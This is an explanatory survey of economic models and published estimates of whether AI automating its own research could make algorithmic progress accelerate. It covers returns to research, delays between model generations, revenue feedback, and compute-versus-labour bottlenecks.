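Suppose that a one percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises AI ability by $q$ percent, and that a one percent rise in ability raises total research effort by $p$ percent. Research effort here combines people, AI researchers and computing power for experiments. It then grows as $A^{pq}$, and putting this into the Jones equation in place of $L$ gives a growth rate of $A^{\lambda pq-\beta}$. Progress accelerates if $\lambda pq$ is greater than $\beta$, or

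$$r \times p \times q > 1$$

In words, the product of three factors must exceed one:

1. the return to research
2. the response of research effort to AI ability
3. the response of AI ability to algorithmic efficiency

The simpler model is the special case in which $p$ times $q$ equals one. In a hypothetical case where $r$ is 1.4, $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 1.2, the product of all three is 0.84, so progress slows down even though $r$ is above one. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and $p$ rises to 0.7, the product is about 1.18 and progress accelerates.

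Scaling laws provide evidence about only the third factor, and only under an assumption. They relate a model's ability to its training compute, while the third factor relates ability to algorithmic efficiency. These relationships are the same if ability depends only on effective compute, meaning that doubling algorithmic efficiency improves a model exactly as much as doubling its compute. Cunningham and colleagues call such progress *scale-free*. Some evidence suggests that new methods mainly help very large training runs. If so, the assumption fails, and a developer with fixed compute would gain less from those methods.

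If the assumption holds, $q$ is about 0.62 when ability means time horizon. With $r$ equal to one, progress would accelerate if a one percent longer time horizon raised research effort by more than 1.6 percent. If ability instead means one divided by the reducible loss, $q$ is 0.154, and each one percent increase in ability would have to raise research effort by more than 6.5 percent. The second requirement is no harder to meet than the first, because the unit of ability cancels out here too.

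Millidge's argument from scaling exponents therefore leaves out the first two factors. Cunningham and colleagues consider the second factor the hardest of the three to measure.

### Generations and delays

In these equations, every improvement helps research at once. In practice, a better training method helps mainly after a company has used it to train, test and deploy a new model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay and asks whether a small extra improvement grows or fades from one generation of AI systems to the next. The answer depends on a *reproduction number*:

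$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a more able system could raise research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system, and $\sigma$ is how fast further progress gets harder. If capability is measured by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, $\chi a$ corresponds to $\lambda$ in the simple AI version of the Jones model and $\sigma$ to $\beta$, so the reproduction number equals $r$.

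Burtsev adds the fraction $\chi$, the share of the potential gain that gets through testing, review and training into the next model. Suppose $a$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.7. If $\chi$ is 0.5, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.71 and an extra improvement fades. If $\chi$ is 0.8, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.14 and the improvement grows. People can remain part of the process if they check and use the AI's work efficiently. A fully autonomous system could have a low $\chi$ if most of its ideas failed their tests.

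The overall pace of research doesn't appear in the formula. If a company doubles its research budget, its models improve faster, but it also uses up the easy ideas faster. In Burtsev's basic model, these effects scale together, so the reproduction number doesn't change. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that improvements are amplifying themselves. For instance, OpenAI's loss has fallen seven times faster since early 2026, which could come from a strong feedback loop or from more chips and staff.

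Researchers could also fail to notice that $\mathcal{R}$ has passed one, because just above that threshold an extra improvement grows so slowly that the change is hard to tell from ordinary progress. To know which side of the threshold a company is on, they would have to measure the feedback itself over several generations.

The delay limits how quickly amplification can happen. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.2, an extra improvement grows by at most 20 percent per generation, so it needs at least 3.8 generations to double. With half a year between generations, doubling takes at least 1.9 years, however much research the company does in the meantime. With a month between generations, the minimum would fall to about four months.

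Davidson and Houlden assume that companies would use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Suppose the pace of progress would double after every five doublings of software if retraining took no time. To halve the length of training as well, a company needs one more doubling, so the pace doubles after every six. This makes the acceleration more gradual but doesn't stop it, and it hardly changed the results of their simulations.

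Improvements also spread between companies. In a hypothetical example, two laboratories each turn one unit of their own improvement into 0.7 units of further improvement, so progress at either would die out on its own. But if each also gains 0.4 units from every unit at the other, one unit at both leads to 1.1 units at both in the next round. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can pass the threshold this way even if none of its members would alone. Measurements inside a single company could therefore miss part of the loop.

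### The work behind each improvement

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a test based on work instead of speed. A system must help build its successor, and that successor must then need less work to make an advance of similar size, or make a larger one with the same resources. Self-improvement counts as recursive only if this continues over several generations. Each system has to improve on itself, because a fixed target takes less work to reach once a system is close to it.

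The test is easier or harder to pass depending on what counts as work. In the Jones model with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.7$, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.62 times as many hours of AI research as the last, so the successor fails if work is measured in research hours. But each doubling also halves the computation needed for an hour of AI research. The next doubling therefore takes only 0.81 times as much computation, so the successor passes by that measure. On a fixed stock of chips, computation is proportional to time, and measuring work in computation makes Sunehag's test equivalent to $r$ being above one.

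When a company keeps buying chips, progress can accelerate even though each improvement takes more computation than the last. If $\beta$ is 1.4, each doubling takes 1.32 times as much computation as the one before. If the company has twice as many chips by then, the doubling takes only 0.66 times as long. Progress would slow down if the company stopped buying chips.

Replacing human labour can have a similar effect. Suppose an improvement takes 1,000 person-days of work, shared among ten people, and ten days of computing on the company's chips. If the two can overlap completely, the improvement takes 100 days. A new coding agent then cuts the work needed for the next improvement to 300 person-days but doubles the computing time to 20 days. That improvement takes 30 days, even though it uses twice as much computation. Once the ten people can finish their work within 20 days, reducing it further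 won't save time, because the computing still takes 20 days.

Sunehag thinks something like this is happening in AI development. Coding agents and outside contractors now produce huge quantities of code and training tasks, which could speed up each new generation even while the total work behind it rises. If a company reports faster progress, it would need to publish its human hours and its computation separately for outsiders to tell whether that progress took less work or more.

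### Why acceleration may be temporary

The exponents in these models are unlikely to stay constant. Training an expert-level AI system will always take some minimum amount of compute, so algorithmic efficiency must have a limit, and improvements should get harder to find as that limit approaches. Davidson and Houlden represent this by lowering $r$ by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit.

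If $r$ starts at 1.2, their central guess, it falls to one after a sixth of the available doublings. Progress accelerates until then and slows down over the remaining five-sixths. In the middle of their range, about 44 doublings separate the first fully automated research from the limit, so acceleration would last for about seven doublings, which is still enough to make AI software more than 100 times better in their units.

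A temporary acceleration could therefore matter a great deal. Davidson and Houlden simulated it many times with different values for the initial jump in speed, $r$ and the distance to the limit. AI made at least three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within one year in about 60 percent of the simulations, and at least ten years' worth in about 20 percent. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers, partly because the distance to the limit is largely guesswork.

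Acceleration might also end long before AI reaches any general limit. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose that two processes each use half of the compute and AI can improve only the first. Doubling the efficiency of that process raises overall efficiency by 33 percent. The next doubling adds 20 percent and the one after that 11 percent. However efficient the first process becomes, overall efficiency can't more than double unless someone improves the second.

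Some parts are also close to their own limits. Code that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can get only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a *growth spurt*, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. They expect the biggest gains from AI where checking a result takes few resources, as in speeding up code, and smaller gains where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of network.

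Burtsev simulates how much feedback might speed up AI progress before a fixed limit stops it. In the simulations, progress gets harder as AI approaches the limit, the delay between generations is half a year, and the fraction of gains that reaches the next system starts at one half and rises. Without feedback, AI gets halfway to the limit in 24 years, a figure Burtsev chose to match surveys of when experts expect human-level AI.

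| Potential gain, $a$ | Highest reproduction number | Years to get halfway | Years to get four-fifths of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the reproduction number stays well below one, but feedback still saves 22 years. In the third row, it is above one only between about 11 and 30 percent of the way to the limit, and never by more than 6 percent. Even so, AI gets four-fifths of the way in about a quarter of the time. Total progress depends on how strong the feedback is along the whole route, including where it is too weak to sustain itself, and crossing one causes no abrupt change.

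Nobody has measured $a$ for real AI development, and Burtsev picked values that would produce very different outcomes, so the table doesn't show which row is most likely. The limit might also move. A new kind of network or training method could make new ideas available, raise the reproduction number above one again and start another period of acceleration.

### Reinvesting revenue in compute

So far, chips have either been constant or come from outside the loop. But a company with a better model can also earn more and buy more chips to make the next model. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the research loop. In their model, growth accelerates if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a plain-language version of this condition, from World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI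 into explosive growth*, each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for acceleration as a sum. In its simplest form, it is

$$\text{research loop} + \text{revenue loop} > 1$$

The research loop is the product of the three factors. The revenue loop is the percentage by which revenue rises when training compute rises by one percent, assuming the company spends a constant share of its revenue on compute. If that revenue also buys compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, there is another positive term.

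Two loops can therefore accelerate progress together even when neither could alone. The earlier estimate puts the revenue loop at 0.68, which is below one and probably still too high for the industry as a whole. At that value, the research loop would have to reach only 0.32 instead of one.

The revenue loop is also likely to be slower. Better code can go into the next model as soon as someone has tested it, whereas new revenue has to pay for chips, data centres and power supplies that take time to build. Cunningham and colleagues left the larger economic loops out of their calibration partly for this reason. They also note that AI companies currently fund most of their spending with investors' money. Companies can therefore buy compute before a model has earned anything, but only while investors expect it to make money.

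Over a longer period, AI could also speed up research outside software, such as work on better chips. In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth heads towards infinity within six years. As with the Jones equation, an infinite result means that the model no longer describes anything real, but growth would already be extremely fast by then. Bottlenecks don't prevent this outcome in their model if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

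## Estimates from research done by humans

Whether AI research would accelerate depends partly on the return to research, $r$, and nearly everything known about $r$ comes from research done by people. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it can be estimated from past progress before AI has done much research of its own. Estimates range from about 0.25 for the American economy to about 5 for computer chips. Estimates for AI software fall on both sides of one. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when $r$ is above one and slows down when it is below.

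### Dividing two growth rates

The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measured research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it, in various industries, products and firms. It was falling everywhere they looked. In their main example, Moore's law, doubling the density of transistors on a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news report on an earlier draft, puts the decline in semiconductor research productivity at about 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, productivity falls 18-fold in a little over 40 years.

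These figures imply a high return. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about 4.2 doublings. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* puts the pace of Moore's law at one doubling every two years, so density doubled about 21 times over the same period. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives an $r$ of about 5.

For the economy as a whole, the return is much lower. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' data on total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. US productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year, a ratio of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own method gives 0.32, which means each doubling of productivity takes more than eight times as much research as the last.

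Research productivity fell in both cases, yet $r$ is far above one for chips and far below one for the economy.

The simple ratio can also be badly wrong. If ten researchers keep improving a program, but a little more slowly each year, their effort isn't growing, so the ratio divides by zero and gives an infinite return, although nothing remarkable is happening. The ratio is most reliable when both growth rates have been steady for a long time.

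When they have enough data, Erdil and colleagues instead fit the Jones equation itself. They add random variation to it and use maximum likelihood estimation to find the values of $\lambda$ (how much extra effort speeds up progress) and $\beta$ (how fast ideas get harder to find) that make the recorded history most probable.

Erdil and colleagues estimate an $r$ of about 0.25 for the American economy. But productivity and research effort rose so closely together that 66 yearly observations provide about as much information about $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately as three independent ones would. They couldn't rule out a $\lambda$ of zero, which would mean that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. Hardly anyone believes that, but the reasons for rejecting it have to come from outside these data.

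### Chess engines and other software

The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each improvement adds. Erdil and colleagues converted the points into computing time, at roughly 100 points per doubling, which gave them 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests of proposed changes the project ran each day.

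Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and its testing by 23 percent, a ratio of 2.4. The fitted equation gives a better estimate of $r$, 0.83, with $\lambda$ at 0.39 and $\beta$ at 0.48. The standard error of this estimate is 0.15, which implies a 90 percent range of roughly 0.6 to 1.1. The simple ratio is therefore almost three times the better estimate in the field with the best data.

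Here the data do suggest that effort matters. If it had no effect, chance would produce a link this strong only about 0.4 percent of the time. But the causation might run the other way, since developers might run more tests when an area looks promising. The tests are also computer experiments, so the estimate is better evidence of the return on experiments than of the return on thinking.

In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight than the others because of the data behind it, and treats it as weak evidence against runaway progress.

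Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for each of four other fields. That is too little data to fit an equation with several unknowns, so they used Bayesian inference. They started with a range of possible values for $r$, from about 0.03 to 37, and gave more weight to those that fitted the observed growth. They measured research effort by the number of different authors publishing on the subject.

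| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Simple ratio | Central estimate of $r$ | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

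SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources, for example in planning deliveries.

All four central estimates are above one, but only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above one, and the data for that field are very thin. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a sentence in another paper's abstract, which says that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

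The 90 percent ranges also assume that the Jones equation is correct, and one data point per field isn't enough to test that. The efficiency measures don't quite match what the AI version of the equation requires, which is how much research a given set of chips can do. Epoch AI points out that the vision figure measures the compute needed for training, while the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much experience a system needs to learn.

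### Adjusting the figures for language models

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use the field estimates to infer a range for language models in four steps.

1. They give the most weight to computer vision, with its $r$ of 1.4, because it is the closest of these fields to leading AI systems. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that $r$ for language models was at least as high.
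2. They raise the estimate, perhaps by as much as a factor of two, because other improvements multiply the gains from better training algorithms. These include fine-tuning, software that lets a model use tools, and methods that make a model think faster.
3. They raise it again, plausibly by another factor of two, because better software gives models new abilities as well as lowering the cost of old ones. This takes their range to about 1 to 4.
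4. They lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power, while their scenario holds it constant.

Eth and Davidson also look at algorithms in general as a rough check. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28 percent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer-science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. That implies an $r$ of about 4, an estimate they advise treating especially cautiously. They add that values of $r$ from 1 to 4 would not be extraordinary compared with hardware, for which Davidson had earlier estimated about 7, or about 5 for graphics chips.

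The field estimates come from data, but the adjustments are mostly judgement, and the final range is wide enough to include almost any outcome. Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling of software takes a month. If $r$ is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the tenth takes 43 years. If $r$ is 2, the tenth takes just over a day.

Davidson also worked through the adjustments using a single number at each step and got 1.2, the central guess that he and Houlden used in their simulations.

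| Step | Estimate of $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start with computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of AI research labour | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the first stage of training | 4 |
| Remove the help from growing compute for experiments | 3 |
| Remove the easy discoveries that came with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns falling before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

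The second step matters most for whether the result exceeds one. Davidson cites small machine-learning experiments that suggest 1.7 doublings of labour for each doubling of training efficiency, and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. He uses 2. If he had used 1 and left the other steps unchanged, the estimate would be about 0.85 before the last step and about 0.35 after it. Davidson's range for $r$ is 0.4 to 3.6.

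The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt started from language models themselves, estimating that algorithmic efficiency was growing 3.5-fold a year and computing power fourfold. Staff numbers were tripling, but the new staff were less skilled on average, so Greenblatt counted this as a doubling of labour. Because people working in parallel get in each other's way, Greenblatt treated that doubling as equivalent to making the existing staff only 1.6 times faster.

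To combine labour with compute, Greenblatt guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would progress 2.5 times more slowly. Since $10^{0.4}$ is about 2.5, compute gets a weight of 0.4 and labour gets 0.6. Total research effort then grows by a factor of $4^{0.4} \times 1.6^{0.6}$, or about 2.3, each year, and

$$r = \frac{\ln 3.5}{\ln 2.3} \approx 1.5$$

This is the return when labour and compute grow together. If only labour grows, the return is 0.6 times as large, or 0.9. (Greenblatt's first version combined the numbers incorrectly, and a reader corrected it.) The result depends heavily on the guess about compute. If researchers with a tenth of the compute would be 3 times slower instead of 2.5 times, it drops to about 0.7.

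Greenblatt had assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency roughly doubles the research AI can do. Davidson replied that it should count as about two doublings, because the AI researchers become more capable as well as more numerous. That would raise the estimate from 0.9 to 1.8. Greenblatt then raised the probability that software alone could sustain an acceleration from about 50 to about 60 percent. Their disagreement was largely about how much a more capable model adds to research, which can't be inferred from historical growth rates for human researchers.

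### New estimates in 2026

Later estimates are still around one. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of $r$, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if $r$ stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, but they stress that the uncertainty is substantial. Eth and Davidson are among the paper's many co-authors, so it isn't a fully independent check on their argument.

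Cunningham and colleagues use figures for AI companies and get an $r$ of one. They take a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They measure growth in research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by how much companies spend on each. They weight by spending because a company trying to keep costs down will spend until another dollar is equally useful on any input, so an input that takes a third of the budget should account for a third of the increase in research effort when all inputs grow slightly.

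Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Nobody outside the companies knows the spending shares, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that total effort triples too. This gives $r = \ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$, but only because they use the same rough number in the numerator and the denominator.

Their paper also lists other estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Combining each with a tripling of effort gives very different returns.

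| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (first stage of training, small models) | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (first stage of training, largest models) | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (first stage of training) | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.14 |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.10 |

The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain, and may now be much higher than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues keep the threefold figure partly because their estimate of efficiency growth is also from 2024, and dividing it by today's growth in effort would underestimate the return.

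Cunningham and colleagues' $r$ covers people, experiments and AI labour together, so it isn't directly comparable with estimates based on the number of researchers alone. If compute stopped growing, adding only labour would bring a lower return, as in Greenblatt's calculation.

### What the historical record leaves out

Counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort, because someone who publishes one paper counts as much as someone who works on the subject all year, and a popular field may attract many people who contribute little. The count also depends on how broadly the field is defined. For a chess engine, it might include only the people working on leading engines or everyone studying game-playing programs. Erdil and colleagues note that the narrower count often grows much faster while a field is young, because it starts from almost zero.

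The computer-vision estimate depends heavily on how research effort is measured. Efficiency doubled every 9 months, and the simple ratio of 1.45 implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. The ratio would be 1 if useful research effort had also doubled every 9 months, and about 2.7 if it had doubled only every two years because most newcomers added little.

The measure of progress is just as uncertain. OpenAI's study of image recognition found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Using a doubling time of 16 months instead of 9, with the same growth in authors, lowers $r$ from 1.45 to about 0.8, so the choice between two published measures of progress in the same field is enough to move $r$ across one. The periods and methods differ, so neither figure refutes the other.

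Longer records would improve these estimates, but many of the techniques that drive current AI progress are only a few years old. Computing power also grew throughout the period studied, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on having more chips.

### Would AI researchers get the same return?

Even a perfect measurement of $r$ would describe only human research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort has the same effect on algorithmic efficiency whether it comes from people, AI or experiments, which lets them use data on past human research to predict what AI would achieve.

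A reader objects to this kind of inference in the comments on *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, an essay that treats $r$ as the key unknown. The reader thinks runaway progress would depend on some mental ability that AI systems could increase but people barely can. For example, AI might learn to reach good designs from far fewer experiments, or develop theory so quickly that people would need 1,000 years to match it. Such abilities have stayed roughly constant in human researchers, so the reader argues that we can't learn from their history what happens when these abilities grow. The reader compares this to predicting how fast COVID-19 would spread using data from before the virus existed.

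The essay accepts this for the later stages of a takeoff, when AI might do research very differently from humans. But early AI labour may be much like a very large human workforce, especially while people still manage it. If the returns on this labour are too low, the first improvements are less likely to build on each other, and AI may not reach the later stages through software alone.

The reader answers that failure at one level of ability would show only that this level wasn't enough, and that the next might be. That is possible, but it makes the claim hard to test. The reader concedes that a long series of such failures would leave time for much more hardware to become available, so a later acceleration might not come from software alone.

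The exponent $\beta$ in the Jones equation depends mainly on the problems being researched, so it should stay about the same when AI does the research, as long as AI looks for the same kinds of improvement as people do. The other exponent, $\lambda$, depends on how well researchers work together. AI copies could raise it by sharing everything they learn, or lower it by all having the same ideas.

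With Stockfish's $\beta$ of 0.48, a modest change in $\lambda$ would matter. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.39 to 0.50 would lift $r$ from 0.83 to about 1.05, while lowering it to 0.30 would reduce $r$ to about 0.63. For most other fields, the data are too poor to estimate the two exponents separately, so nobody can make this correction with confidence.

In effect, the reader objects that $\beta$ could change too, because a better thinker might find easy improvements that people have overlooked. If so, estimates from human research could understate the return, but the objection doesn't support any particular higher number.

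The essay suggests evidence that would depend less on the comparison with people. A randomised trial could measure what extra labour adds to AI research. Progress that kept accelerating after chip supplies neared their limits would also be strong evidence that labour was driving it. The author expects reasonably decisive evidence by 2030, partly because AI will be doing more of the research by then.

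## Whether better methods still need more compute and data

AI researchers have had more chips to work with almost every year, so we can't tell from their record how fast they would find better methods without that growth. Testing an idea takes compute, and some ideas may help only in very large training runs. Self-improvement could therefore slow down at a company with a fixed stock of chips, even if its AI researchers kept getting better. Epoch AI points out in a reply to a reader that forecasts depend on how much compute matters, so it isn't enough to say that it does.

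### Replacing experiments with thinking

AI research combines thinking, which people or AI can do, with compute for experiments. The two are *substitutes* if more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for example because a good researcher can predict which ideas will fail. They are *complements* if more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with lorries and drivers.

The *elasticity of substitution*, written $\sigma$, measures how easily one input replaces another. If compute becomes one percent cheaper relative to wages, a company that keeps its costs down will use $\sigma$ percent more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes if $\sigma$ is above one and complements if it is below one. The usual formula for research effort $F$ is

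$$F = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

where $K$ is compute for experiments, $L$ is labour and $\alpha$ is the weight on compute. (In the scaling laws, $\alpha$ meant something else.)

With $\sigma$ and $\alpha$ both at 0.5, the formula simplifies to $F = 2/(1/K + 1/L)$. Suppose a company starts with one unit of each input, so $F$ is 1, and then adds AI researchers but no compute for experiments. Ten times the labour raises $F$ to $2/(1 + 0.1)$, or 1.82. A thousand times the labour raises it to 1.998, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2.

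| $\sigma$ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

If ideas keep getting harder to find while research effort is stuck near a ceiling, progress slows down. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each value of $\sigma$ implies for self-improvement on fixed hardware. In the notation of the Jones equation, their conditions for lasting acceleration are:

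- With $\sigma$ above one, the return to research $r$ must exceed one, as in the simple model.
- With $\sigma$ equal to one, $r$ multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed one.
- With $\sigma$ below one, $\beta$ must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

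### Four companies and two answers

To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and compared the price of compute relative to wages with the amount of research compute per employee.

Their first version gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes. At that value, halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use about six times as much compute per employee.

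The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments a company could run, which is research compute divided by training compute. This gives a $\sigma$ of −0.10. $\sigma$ can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more near-frontier experiments.

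The answers differ because, relative to wages, compute became much cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies bought so much of the cheaper compute that it took a growing share of their spending, as one would expect if compute and staff were substitutes. But training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, which made near-frontier experiments more expensive. That companies still spent a growing share on compute suggests they couldn't easily replace those experiments with staff.

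The price data are better for the first version. But adding training compute to the calculation changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that version were right.

Neither estimate is reliable, largely because Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that in 2024 OpenAI's experiments took 90 percent of its research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio for every company and year wouldn't change $\sigma$, but a ratio that changed over time would.

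A direct test would give research teams random amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the much cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### The return when compute is fixed

Ho and Whitfill use the middle case, a $\sigma$ of one, to correct estimates of the return to research. They look at the period after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when algorithmic efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year (a factor of $e^{1.1}$, or about three), OpenAI's staff at 0.85 and its spending on compute at 1.3.

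If labour had been the only input to research, $r$ would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. But OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which gives compute a share of 59 percent. Counting only research staff, and including their equity and other research costs, raises compute's share to about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill settle on two thirds, which leaves one third for labour. If spending shares reflect how much each input contributes, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by only $2^{1/3}$, an increase of 26 percent. With fixed compute, the return is therefore a third of 1.3, or about 0.4.

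Even a starting estimate of $r = 1.3$ is too high, because it counts progress from growing compute as progress from labour. The weighted growth of compute and labour was $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1.3 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.85$, or 1.15, so $r$ was about 0.96 when both grew and would be about 0.32 with fixed compute. Ho and Whitfill's estimates from counts of published papers, which ran from 1.2 to 1.9, fall to between 0.4 and 0.6 with fixed compute. All of these fixed-compute estimates are well below the threshold of one.

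Most of the reduction comes from the share assigned to compute. Greenblatt gave compute a weight of 0.4 and got a return to labour of 0.9. With a weight of two thirds, the same calculation gives about 0.4. A company's budget is better evidence than a guess, but it reflects what another dollar of each input was worth when researchers were human and scarce, so it doesn't show how a company would work with a million AI researchers.

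### Davidson's replies

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson responds to the objection that compute will bottleneck progress. Researchers at Epoch AI had taken a $\sigma$ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. If labour and compute have equal weights, this value would cap progress at about six times its current speed, no matter how many AI researchers a company had.

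Davidson doubts manufacturing is a good guide. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure only the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every employee to the level of the best one would speed up progress sixfold. Estimates of $\sigma$ over longer periods also tend to be closer to one, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around whatever input is plentiful. AIs doing research might reorganise in days or weeks.

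Davidson's main argument is that there are several ways to improve AI. Researchers could run smaller experiments, design better ones, stop unpromising ones early, or build better software around existing models. Compute would have to limit all of these to stop the acceleration. The acceleration could plausibly continue this way for a while, but each method has limits. For example, a company that already stops bad experiments early can't save the same compute again.

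Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. When a method becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow, so acceleration is possible even if they are complements. If the number of experiments grew in proportion to efficiency, Ho and Whitfill's reduction to a third would no longer apply.

A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count. A better method makes experiments and the largest model more efficient by the same factor, so researchers can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Davidson replies that this argument wrongly predicts a slowdown in algorithmic progress. Training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips for a decade, so near-frontier experiments have become scarcer, yet algorithmic progress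 hasn't slowed.

Davidson's best guess is that $\sigma$ is between 0.83 and one. The ceiling would then be at least 32 times the current pace and might have little effect early on. With ten times the labour, research effort in the table is 2.8 for a $\sigma$ of 0.83 and 3.2 for a $\sigma$ of one. With a thousand times the labour, the two values differ by a factor of three. The ceiling of 32 assumes equal weights on the two inputs. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the ceiling for the same $\sigma$ is below 8, which Davidson would consider implausibly low.

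Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The range is a judgement about what AI researchers could do, because nobody has measured $\sigma$ under similar conditions.

### Gains that grow with scale

Davidson's point about the past decade assumes that algorithmic progress was independent of the growth in training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues, gives reason to doubt this. They set out to explain an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language models. The fitted model implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

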